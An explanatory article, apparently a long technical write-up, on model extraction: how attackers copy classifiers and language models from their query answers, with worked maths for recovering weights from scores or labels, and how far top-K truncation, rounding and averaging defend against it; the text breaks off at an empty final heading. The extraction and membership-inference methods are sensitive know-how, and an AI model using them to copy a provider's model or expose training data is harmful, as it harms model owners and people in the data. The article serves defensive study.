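# Top-K truncation and neighbourhood averaging as defences against model extraction

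## What can someone learn about a model by querying it?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or recovering its internal parameters, from its answers to queries. Companies often keep their models on their own servers and sell access: a customer sends an input, and the company returns all or part of the model's answer. The provider is whoever runs the model and decides what each answer contains, and the extractor is whoever sends queries to build a copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences, traces the idea to 2005 but dates most of the work from 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues showed how few queries it takes to extract simple models.

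Top-K truncation and neighbourhood averaging are simple defences that work by making each answer less informative. The information they remove depends on what a full answer contains.

### From an input to a score

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a higher logit means that the model favours that class more. Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂, …, the score of class i is

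pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a model gives a photograph logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the score vector (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). The hard label is just the name of the top class, "cat".

The score vector reveals much more than the ranking. The logarithm of the ratio between two scores equals the difference between their logits (here ln(0.867/0.117) ≈ 2), so anyone who receives all the scores to enough decimal places can compute the logits up to a shared additive constant.

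A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) writes this computation as softmax(W · g(p)). The function g turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers called the hidden state, the matrix W turns the hidden state into one logit per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. To write text, the service picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A chat user sees only the tokens picked, but some interfaces also return log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) for the top few candidates.

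### Building a copy

Extraction by training has three steps. The extractor chooses inputs, records the provider's answers, and trains a copy on the resulting pairs.

The inputs used to query a model need not resemble the provider's training data. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that about half used images from outside the problem domain and about a quarter used artificial ones. Some extractors pick inputs at random. Others use active learning, which means choosing each new query based on how much information its answer is likely to add.

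The training step uses a standard technique called distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large model into a small one that takes less compute to run. They trained the small model to match the large model's score vectors as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σₖ yₖ log qₖ, where y is the target and q is the copy's own score vector. If the target is a hard label, only the term for that class is nonzero, whereas every class contributes if the target is a score vector. Even the small scores matter. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely still to be mistaken for a carrot, and a model trained on the scores learns that structure.

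In their experiments with handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set. The same network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match a larger network's scores, and the larger network itself made 67. In another run, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they adjusted a single bias value, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It can only have learned to do this from the scores that the larger network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

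Distillation usually softens the scores first, by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 2, the scores in the cat example become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the lower-ranked classes weigh more in training. An extractor can do this without seeing any logits, because raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same vector.

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tested the whole procedure on a large classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. Their simulated extractor queried it with about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection, and trained a copy on its answers instead of ImageNet's labels. The best copy reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the same training on ImageNet's labels. The classifier's answers were therefore more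 useful for training than the public labels, although the copy stayed far below the original's 84.2% accuracy.

### What counts as success

An extractor may want a copy that does the task well, a copy that behaves like the original, or the parameters themselves. Jagielski and colleagues separate these goals because a copy can't both match the original and be correct where the original makes mistakes.

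Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the copy and the original give the same label, mistakes included. Take 100 test images, of which the original labels 90 correctly, and two copies:

| | Both right | Copy right, original wrong | Same mistake | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 86 | 6 | 1 | 92% | 87% |
| Copy B | 86 | 0 | 9 | 86% | 95% |

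Copy A performs better than Copy B and even the original, but Copy B matches the original more closely. A full comparison also includes the query budget, which is the number of queries the extractor can make. If A took 1,000 queries and B took 50,000, B's extra fidelity required fifty times as many queries.

When the original model labels an input correctly, a copy that agrees with it is also right. A copy's accuracy and fidelity can therefore differ by no more than the original's error rate, which is small for a very accurate classifier. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the accuracy and fidelity of their copies always differed by less than one percentage point. Oliynyk and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that copies reproduce a model's correct labels much better than its errors, so a provider's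 more accurate models are also easier to copy faithfully.

With free text, the gap between a copy's task accuracy and its fidelity can be wide. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests six extraction methods on the same language model with 1,000 queries each, and measures fidelity by how similar the copy's wording is to the original's. One method, Model Leeching, trains the copy only on the answer it parses out of each response. Its copy averaged 61.05% on six benchmarks, about the same as the 61.10% of a copy trained on full responses, but its wording was much less like the original's, with a fidelity score of 0.073 against 0.337.

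The query budget is an equally unreliable measure of effort. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 queries produced a copy with 53% accuracy under plain training and 88% when the extractor also trained on images it had never sent to the provider. More queries do not always help. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Model Leeching's copy became less accurate when the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 queries. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries, since a single final figure can hide whether an attack took ten queries or millions.

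There is also a limit to how closely a trained copy can match the original, even without a defence. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on the original's exact training set, varying only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images, but on only about 60% of random-noise inputs. So a reported fidelity of 90% under a defence should be compared with the fidelity of a copy made without the defence, which may be well below 100%.

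An extractor cannot recover a model's exact parameters from its answers alone, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves all the network's answers the same. The most an extractor can recover is a functionally equivalent network, which matches the original on every possible input.

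Jagielski and colleagues achieved this, or very nearly, for networks with one hidden layer. They moved the input along a straight line and looked for kinks in the output, each of which marks a point where one ReLU unit switches on or off. The change in slope across a kink gives that unit's weights up to a sign, which a further step determines. The attack needs raw logits at 64-bit precision. A provider who returns only labels therefore blocks it, but an attacker can still copy the model by training on those labels, which is one reason to judge a defence against each goal separately.

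### Why providers object

The most obvious reason to copy a model is money. Training takes computing power, data and a lot of expert trial and error, and a rival with a decent copy can sell the same service without paying for most of it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) examines a recent form of this copying, in which someone collects a language model's answers through many accounts.

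A copy is also useful for preparing other attacks. The extractor can search it at leisure for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier err. Many of these also work on the original, and more do when the copy's fidelity is high. A copy can also put private data at risk through membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given record was in the training data. This works better when the copy closely reproduces the original's confidence. With a hospital's model, an attacker could learn whether a particular patient's file was used.

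### Two ways to say less

Top-K truncation returns only the K highest-ranked classes or tokens. In the cat example, K = 2 gives "cat 0.867, dog 0.117" with scores and "cat, dog" without them, while K = 1 without a score gives the hard label. Truncation is very easy to implement, and it removes the low-ranked scores that distillation uses. According to Oliynyk and colleagues' 2025 review, full probabilities produced better copies than labels in every paper that compared them, so there is some reason to expect truncation to help.

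Neighbourhood averaging changes the question that the model answers. Instead of running the model once on the submitted input x, the provider runs it on many inputs close to x and returns the mean score or the majority vote. With n small random changes δ₁, …, δₙ, the mean is

g(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x + δᵢ),

where f is the base model and g the smoothed model that users see. If 930 of 1,000 slightly noisy versions of a photograph come out as "cat" and 70 as "dog", the majority vote is "cat". Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, uses the same construction. The hope in the case of extraction is that fine detail in f, such as the exact course of the boundary between two classes, blurs in the average. The obvious price is a thousand runs of the model for one answer.

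Both measures differ from a large family of defences that falsify answers by deliberately changing what the model computed. A truncated answer is incomplete, but everything in it is true of the base model at x. An averaged answer is true of g, up to sampling error, though it may be false of f at x. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues describes one falsifying defence that distorts scores to misdirect the copy's training, and another that returns wrong labels for inputs unlike the model's usual ones.

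Repeating a query gains an extractor nothing under truncation, because the second answer is identical to the first. Under averaging with fresh noise, repetition gives a more precise estimate of g(x), which is the value the provider meant to return anyway. Random falsification is more fragile, because an extractor can average the distortion away by sending the same input many times. Yan and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, defeated a noise-adding defence with duplicated queries.

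These defences also affect honest users, because a provider often cannot tell them from attackers and so has to degrade the answers for everyone. Liu and colleagues found that detectors of suspicious queries caught the follow-up queries generated by one extraction method, but could hardly distinguish queries drawn from an ordinary pool from normal traffic. Removing the scores does not affect a user who only wants to sort holiday photographs, but a user who sends every case scored below 0.9 to a human reviewer can no longer do so. Averaging still returns a score, but a different one, and near a class boundary it can change the label too. No setting of K or of the noise solves the underlying problem that a correct label is useful to a customer and to someone training a copy for the same reason.

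## How much does a top-K answer withhold?

A provider who truncates answers has to decide how many classes to name and whether to include their scores. The second decision usually matters more. Suppose a classifier with six classes, A to F, gives an input the scores (0.50, 0.02, 0.30, 0.02, 0.15, 0.01). *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) uses these numbers to show how an extractor can work around a top-2 answer, and they can also be used to compare the other variants.

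### One score vector, several shorter answers

The shortest useful answer is the hard label, "A". If two classes tie for the top score, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) defines the hard label as the one listed first. A ranked list of labels extends this to K classes. For K = 2 it is "A, C", which gives the order but not the difference between the two scores. For K = 4 the provider needs a tie rule, because B and D have equal scores.

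With scores, the top-2 answer becomes "A 0.50, C 0.30". All six scores must sum to one, so the user also learns that the other four classes share 0.20. Yuan and colleagues assume that the extractor will notice the truncation, since it is easy to spot, and will give each missing class an equal share of 0.05. The largest error is in the score for E, which is actually 0.15.

The provider can hide the leftover by renormalising, which means dividing the two scores by their sum of 0.80. The answer is then "A 0.625, C 0.375". The ratio between the two scores is unchanged, so the extractor still learns that the logits of A and C differ by ln(5/3), or about 0.51. The extractor can also work out that the true score of A is at most 0.625, if the other classes all score zero, and at least 0.25, because none of the four missing classes can score higher than C.

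Rounding keeps every class but drops digits. Rounded to one decimal place, the example becomes (0.5, 0.0, 0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.0). The three smallest scores are now zero, so coarse rounding works much like truncation with a K that varies by input.

The table compares what an extractor could train on in each case. The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences from the true scores, so zero means a perfect reconstruction and one means no overlap.

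| Answer | Vector the extractor can train on | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| A 0.50 | (0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.25 |
| A 0.625, C 0.375 (renormalised) | (0.625, 0, 0.375, 0, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
| A 0.50, C 0.30 | (0.50, 0.05, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 |
| All six, to one decimal place | (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0) | 0.05 |
| A 0.50, C 0.30, E 0.15 | (0.50, 0.017, 0.30, 0.017, 0.15, 0.017) | 0.01 |

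The top three scores out of six give the extractor almost everything. When the model is confident, one score is enough. If A had 0.98, the other five classes would share 0.02, so the extractor could estimate their scores with little error. Truncation with scores therefore withholds the most on inputs where the model is less confident.

The distance does understate the loss of relations between small scores. E's true score is fifteen times F's, but after the top-2 answer the extractor treats the two as equal. Hinton and colleagues' distillation experiments relied on such relations.

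### Counting the bits

Counting the different answers the provider could have sent gives a more general comparison. If there are N possibilities, an answer carries at most log₂ N bits. A hard label from a model with 1,000 classes therefore carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Five ranked labels can take 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 forms, so they carry at most just under 50 bits. A full score vector has 999 independent numbers, since the last follows from the sum, and at 32 bits per number it can carry up to about 32,000 bits.

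Even coarse scores add a lot of information. In the six-class example, a hard label carries at most 2.6 bits, and two ranked labels carry at most 4.9. If the provider attaches scores in whole hundredths, the top-2 answer can carry almost 16 bits, and the full vector can carry between 26 and 27.

These figures are maximums, and most answers reveal much less. An extractor who can already predict a yes-or-no answer with 99% confidence learns only 0.08 bits from it on average. This is why extractors prefer inputs near a class boundary, where they can't guess the label.

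The most important measure of leakage is how far the answers narrow down the possible models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), which studies how to test a model for bias with few queries, measures this directly. If 1,000 models were possible at the start and only 20 are consistent with the answers so far, the answers have leaked log₂(1,000/20) ≈ 5.64 bits about the model's identity.

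The same arithmetic gives a minimum number of queries. If an extractor wants 40 unknown numbers to a precision of 10 bits each, it needs 400 bits in total, and therefore at least 400 queries to a provider that returns one of two labels. *SoK* reports a similar bound for a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units. The number of label queries must grow at least in proportion to d × h, the number of weights in that layer. If the provider also returns gradients, which show how the score reacts to a small change in each input feature, the number of queries grows only with h log h, because each gradient contains d numbers. These bounds set a minimum number of queries but don't make extraction impossible.

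### Solving for the weights, or searching for the boundary

The price is easiest to work out for binary logistic regression, a simple and very common classifier with two classes. For an input x with d features, the score of the positive class is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))),

where w contains one weight per feature and β is a constant. The logarithm of the odds undoes the exponential:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

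Each score therefore gives the extractor one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries at linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for them.

Suppose a model has two features, with weights of 2 and −1, and a constant β of 0.5. The extractor sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives scores of 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.3775. The log-odds of these scores are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first is β, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

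In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) ran this attack on models they had trained on various data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same labels as its original on all the inputs they tested. Google then charged at least $0.50 per thousand predictions, so copying the largest model would have cost about six cents at that minimum rate. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training on more records does not protect a provider any better.

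If a binary classifier returns only its top class with the score, it withholds nothing, because the two scores sum to one and the client can calculate the other.

With more classes, truncation does slow the extractor down. Softmax regression, the multiclass version of the same model, has one set of weights per class, and the ratio of any two scores satisfies

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (βᵢ − βⱼ).

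With ten classes and 64 features, a full score vector gives nine independent equations, so 65 exact answers would determine every difference between the weights, which is all the scores depend on. A renormalised top-2 answer gives only one equation, which raises the minimum to 585 queries. The extractor also has to find inputs that bring each class into the top two. If a class never reaches the top two, its weights stay unknown, which is one of the few things that truncation that still returns scores can hide completely.

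Without the scores, the extractor has to search for the boundary where the label changes, because the label of a logistic regression only shows whether w·x + β is positive or negative. Starting from one input of each class, the extractor queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the original distance, and twenty to within about a millionth.

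Each boundary point gives the equation w·x + β = 0, and d such points generally determine the boundary. For 40 features at ten queries per point, that is 400 queries plus a few to find starting points. Tramèr and colleagues used Lowd and Meek's earlier line-search attack and needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as with scores. At Google's minimum price, that raises the cost from two cents to about a dollar. For multiclass models, they instead trained copies on labels and needed 26,000 queries on average, which would have cost $13, to reach more than 99.9% agreement with the original.

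An extractor that sees only labels can recover the boundary but not the provider's confidence. Multiplying every weight and the constant by ten changes the scores but not the sign of w·x + β, so every label stays the same. In the two-feature example, the input (0.1, 0) has a score of 0.668 with the original weights and 0.999 with the larger ones, and no number of labels can distinguish the two models. An extractor with some correctly labelled data can choose a scale that fits the error rate on that data, which gives the copy a usable confidence, though not necessarily the original's.

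Rounded scores don't have this protection. With scores in hundredths, the answer switches from 0.61 to 0.62 where the exact score is 0.615, and the extractor can find that point by bisection, as it would a class boundary. Two such points with known scores are enough to work out the scale along a line. The extractor therefore needs more queries for each exact value but can still find it. Often the rounded scores are accurate enough to use directly. If the provider rounds the three scores in the example to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, solving the equations gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, which is close to the truth. This direct method fails only for very confident answers, because a score that rounds to 1.00 has infinite log-odds.

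Neural networks have many boundaries that bend wherever an internal unit switches on or off, which makes their parameters much harder to recover from labels alone, but recovery is still possible for small networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of width 16, trained on small images of digits and clothing. The extracted networks matched the originals' labels more than 98% of the time.

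It is less clear how far this extends to larger models. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes an earlier claim that the work grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Even one unit that is almost always switched on can block the attack until the extractor recovers its parameters. The obvious way to recover them is to find an input that switches the unit off, but such inputs become exponentially harder to find as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes a way around this using information from deeper layers. Withholding scores may well make the exact parameters of a large, deep network impractical to recover, but an extractor could still train a working copy on the labels.

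### Where the proposal came from

Researchers first tested rounding and truncation partly as defences against attacks other than model extraction, which explains some of the early optimism about them. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed people's faces from a facial recognition model in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Their attack starts with an image, changes it slightly, and keeps the changes that raise the model's score for a chosen person. When they rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

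This worked because small changes to an image usually don't change a rounded score, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Solving equations doesn't depend on such small differences. Fredrikson and colleagues noted that they had not checked whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding, for example by making larger changes.

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues considered the same measures against extraction. They called the approach "prediction API minimization", in which the provider returns no more than honest applications need. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than their best attack using only labels. Of the services they studied, BigML already reported only five decimal places, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits.

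Rounding protected decision trees better. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions until they reach an end point called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score, so an unusual score such as 0.8317 identifies the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues used this to map trees by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score. They needed 1,150 queries to map one credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves. Rounding can give different leaves the same score, and rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees they tested. For two of the trees, rounding didn't help until scores were cut to two decimals.

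*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tests top-K truncation as a defence against attackers who want to know whether a record was in the training data. The reasoning was that most classes in a large model have tiny scores that customers can do without. In a test on shopping records with 100 classes, the attack was 92% accurate with either the full score vector or the top three scores, and 89% accurate with the top score alone. The only large drop came from removing that score too and returning just the predicted class, which reduced accuracy to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

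Dropping 97 of 100 scores gave no measurable protection, and even the label alone leaked some information about which records were in the training set. A model that has memorised its training data labels those records correctly more often than new ones, so an attacker who knows the right answers can guess that every correctly labelled record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) later found both top-K truncation and coarser scores ineffective against a baseline attack.

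### What honest users lose

Truncation never changes the top label, so it has no effect on a model's accuracy. The 2016 membership study reported that its defences did not reduce accuracy, but for truncation this is true by construction and is little evidence of how much users lose. Yuan and colleagues describe top-1 answers as a very strong defence that leaves normal users with very limited information. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that omitting the scores significantly reduces the value of the service. How much the missing information matters depends on what the user does with the answer.

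A shop that suggests five products only needs a ranked list. Withholding scores does more harm to users who send low-scoring cases to a human reviewer, especially if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. With labels alone, a bank can still check a sample of past cases and find, say, that 90% of the "approve" labels were right. But this average applies equally to clear and borderline cases, so the bank can't use it to choose which cases need a second look.

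Renormalised scores can be worse than no scores if the provider does not disclose the renormalisation. Suppose a user reviews every case with a top score below 0.6. In the six-class example, the true score of 0.50 would trigger a review, but the renormalised 0.625 would not. The problem is greatest when the model is unsure, because the missing classes then have the largest share of the total score.

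Low-ranked classes can also matter in their own right. Suppose the six classes are diagnoses and E is a dangerous but treatable disease. If missing E is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the test is worthwhile whenever the probability of E is above 1/21, or about 5%. The model puts it at 15%, but a top-2 answer omits E. From the leftover probability of 0.20, a doctor can infer only that E's probability is between 0 and 0.20. Raising K to three would reveal E's probability for this patient, but E might rank fifth for another. The doctor can be sure of learning E's probability only if K is at least five, because the leftover then belongs to a single missing class. A provider could instead return every class whose score exceeds a threshold, but this would give extractors more information on the inputs where truncation with scores protects best.

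Auditors also lose information when a model returns only labels. They can still compare error rates between groups if they know the correct answers, but they need scores to check whether a score of 0.8 is equally reliable for men and women. They also need scores to spot small effects. If changing the name on a loan application lowers its score from 0.71 to 0.66 and the cut-off is 0.5, the label stays the same. To find the effect from labels alone, an auditor has to look for applications near the cut-off and change the name on each. That takes many more queries, and the search closely resembles an extractor's.

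## Does top-K truncation stop a classifier from being copied?

Truncation makes a classifier harder to copy, but it usually doesn't prevent copying. An extractor who has suitable images and starts from a pretrained network can build a good copy from hard labels alone. Withholding scores lowers the copy's quality more when the extractor can make only a few queries or has only unsuitable images, and a few of the label-only copies in the literature are nearly useless.

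A clean test of truncation needs two copies that differ only in the answers they learned from. Few studies include such a pair, because researchers tend to fix the type of answer and vary the attack. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), one of the two attacks collects the original's full scores, while Oliynyk and colleagues gave every extractor in their 2025 experiments only labels. Comparing such studies can't separate the effect of truncation from the effects of different images, budgets and starting networks.

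### Unrelated photographs

The label-only attacks that Tramèr and colleagues ran on linear models in 2016 also worked on small neural networks. The researchers sent each network random inputs, allowing 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 on average, and trained a copy on the labels. The copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs. At Google's minimum price at the time, those queries would have cost about $54. The researchers thought more queries might improve the copies, but weren't sure that the attack would then still be cheaper than using the service honestly.

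At 100 queries per parameter, copying ResNet-34, a common image classifier with about 21 million parameters, would take about two billion queries, which seems impractical. Later attacks need far fewer because the copy only has to match the original on ordinary photographs, and because they start from a network already trained to recognise objects on a public image collection.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that an extractor can copy a classifier without access to the provider's training data or knowledge of what the classes mean. The extractor sends photographs from an unrelated collection, records the score vectors, and trains its own network on the pairs. Orekondy and colleagues put the cost of a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service at as little as $30. Their main attack assumes full score vectors, but they also discuss truncation and rounding as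 possible defences.

Scores help an extractor much more in some attacks than in others. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the attack against five classifiers of their own, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs. With full scores, the copy of a traffic-sign classifier reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for the original, and the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.2%, compared with 94.6%. The attack did worse on a classifier that grades eye disease from retina images, where the copy reached 53.5% and the original 71.1%. When Atli and colleagues returned only the predicted class, the attack became less effective. On CIFAR-10, the label-only copy reached 53.6%, according to figures that Oliynyk and colleagues collected.

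Their collection includes two more direct comparisons on CIFAR-10 in which the extractor sends unrelated photographs. In one, the extractor chooses the photographs by active learning. In the other, it applies model inversion, which uses the original classifier's answers to make the images more like that classifier's training data.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier | Queries | Full scores | Labels only | Measure |
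|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, as rebuilt by Atli and colleagues | 100,000 | 88.2% | 53.6% | Accuracy |
| Active learning | 10,000 | 77.3% | 64.2% | Fidelity |
| Model inversion | 10,000 | 77.8% | 75.4% | Fidelity |

Withholding the scores lowered the extractor's results by 35 points in one attack and about two in another, so the effect depends heavily on the attack method. The active-learning attack made up the loss with more queries. Its copy reached 78.4% fidelity with 30,000 labels, slightly more than with 10,000 score vectors. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the 20,000 extra queries would cost $10.

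The 53.6% result is therefore poor evidence that labels protect a classifier from someone with unrelated photographs. A newer attack in the same collection combines active learning with self-supervised learning, which trains on images without labels. Its copy of a 92.2% accurate classifier reached 83.1% accuracy with 30,000 labels, less than a third of the number in the Knockoff Nets test. Another attack merges pairs of unrelated images into new ones. Its copy reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the original, but Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that it needed more than a million queries.

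### Artificial images

Some extractors have no photographs. In ES Attack, Yuan and colleagues start from random noise, train a copy on the provider's answers, use the copy to design better images, and repeat. To design an image, the extractor picks a random score vector and adjusts the pixels until the copy returns a similar one.

They tested truncation at K = 1 with the score included, and the extractor again split the remaining probability equally among the missing classes. The four data sets contain house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST).

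| Data set | Original | Copy, full scores | Copy, top class with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.94% | 93.19% | 88.76% | −4.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.93% | 80.79% | 69.64% | −11.15 |
| MNIST | 99.10% | 92.03% | 95.43% | +3.40 |
| KMNIST | 95.67% | 90.37% | 91.11% | +0.74 |

The copy's accuracy falls by 2.86 points on average, with a clear drop on CIFAR-10 and a gain on two of the other sets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that truncation works only on CIFAR-10. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. When the researchers rounded the MNIST scores to two decimals, which should hardly help an extractor, the copy's accuracy rose from 92.03% to 96.69%. Differences of three or four points in this table are therefore weak evidence without repeated runs.

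The truncation was also mild. Oliynyk and colleagues list the CIFAR-10 result under labels, but the extractor could see from the top score how confident the original was. ES Attack's nearest test to hard labels rounds the scores to whole numbers, so that a class scored above 0.5 becomes 1 and everything else becomes 0. With this rounding, the copies still exceeded 80% accuracy on the two sets of handwritten characters.

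Yuan and colleagues count about 120 million queries for each of the easier datasets and 750 million for CIFAR-10, which would have cost $187,500 at Amazon's prices. An extractor with that many queries can succeed even if it learns very little from each, so the test provides almost no evidence about truncation at small query budgets.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, copied a classifier with far fewer queries, using true hard labels. They train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the copy. The generator learns to imitate a set of reference pictures and to produce a mix of images that the copy assigns evenly across all the classes.

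Spreading the generated images evenly across classes matters more when the provider returns only labels. If none of the images gets the label "frog", the copy has no examples of that class to train on. With full scores, every answer would at least include a value for "frog". Without a push towards balance, some CIFAR-10 classes received very few images, and adding one raised the copy's accuracy by about 6 points.

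Sanyal and colleagues used different reference pictures to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.59% accurate. They allowed 8 million queries when the classifier returned labels and 20 million when it returned scores.

| Reference pictures | Copy, full scores | Copy, labels only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.7 |
| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 90.88% | 85.53% | 5.4 |
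| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 93.96% | 92.06% | 1.9 |

The unequal budgets favour the copies trained on scores, but probably not by much, because accuracy stopped improving within 8 million queries in a separate label-only test. In the table, truncation seems to matter less as the extractor's pictures become more varied. When the extractor used photographs from 40 classes, none of them in CIFAR-10, the provider gained less than two points by withholding every score.

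The label-only attack was also improving quickly. Zi Wang's 2021 method used 4 billion queries to make a copy with 50.2% accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues attacked a similar classifier, with almost the same accuracy, and their copy reached 85.9% with one five-hundredth as many queries.

Generated images sometimes work less well for copying a classifier when it returns only labels instead of scores. Oliynyk and colleagues list one attack whose copy reached 84.7% with scores and 29.6% with labels. The attack used 13 million queries with scores and 6 million with labels, but having about half as many queries hardly explains a gap of 55 points.

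### Photographs of the right things

Someone who wants to copy a classifier of animals and vehicles can usually find pictures of animals and vehicles. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that only 18% of the 44 papers they reviewed had tested this situation, although it is probably the most threatening. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and made 180 copies of each, all from hard labels, with 1,000 to 45,000 queries.

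The table gives the accuracy of copies of one of these classifiers, a ResNet-34 that was 93.61% accurate. The copies are smaller ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The extractor sends the provider's own training images, images of the same ten classes from another dataset (CINIC-10), or generated images.

| Labels | Provider's training images | CINIC-10 | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
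| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The middle column shows the most realistic case. An extractor who has never seen the training data gets within about four points of the original's accuracy with 45,000 labels, fewer than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. With generated pictures, active learning raised accuracy at 10,000 queries from 73.7% to 78.5%.

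In the first column, the best copy is more accurate than the original. The provider trained the original from scratch, whereas the copy had already been trained on ImageNet. The copy's fidelity was 93.4%, so the two models disagreed on about one image in fifteen. An even more accurate ResNet-34 copy matched over 98% of the original's correct labels but only 21% of its mistakes.

These experiments included no copies trained on scores, so they can't show how much truncation reduced a copy's accuracy. Results from other papers give a rough idea. With full probabilities and 1,000 of the provider's training images, Jagielski and colleagues reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for Oliynyk and colleagues' best-optimised ResNet-18 copy trained on labels. Jagielski and colleagues reached 93.3% with 4,000 queries, compared with 90.2% for Oliynyk and colleagues with 5,000. Some of the difference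 arose because Jagielski and colleagues were copying a more accurate original.

Another attack in the comparison received full probabilities and reached 82.3% at 1,000 queries and 92.5% at 10,000, slightly worse than Oliynyk and colleagues did with labels. A good attack using labels can therefore match a weaker one using probabilities. This is a problem for providers because they can choose what the classifier returns but can't control which attack is used.

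### Why labels are enough

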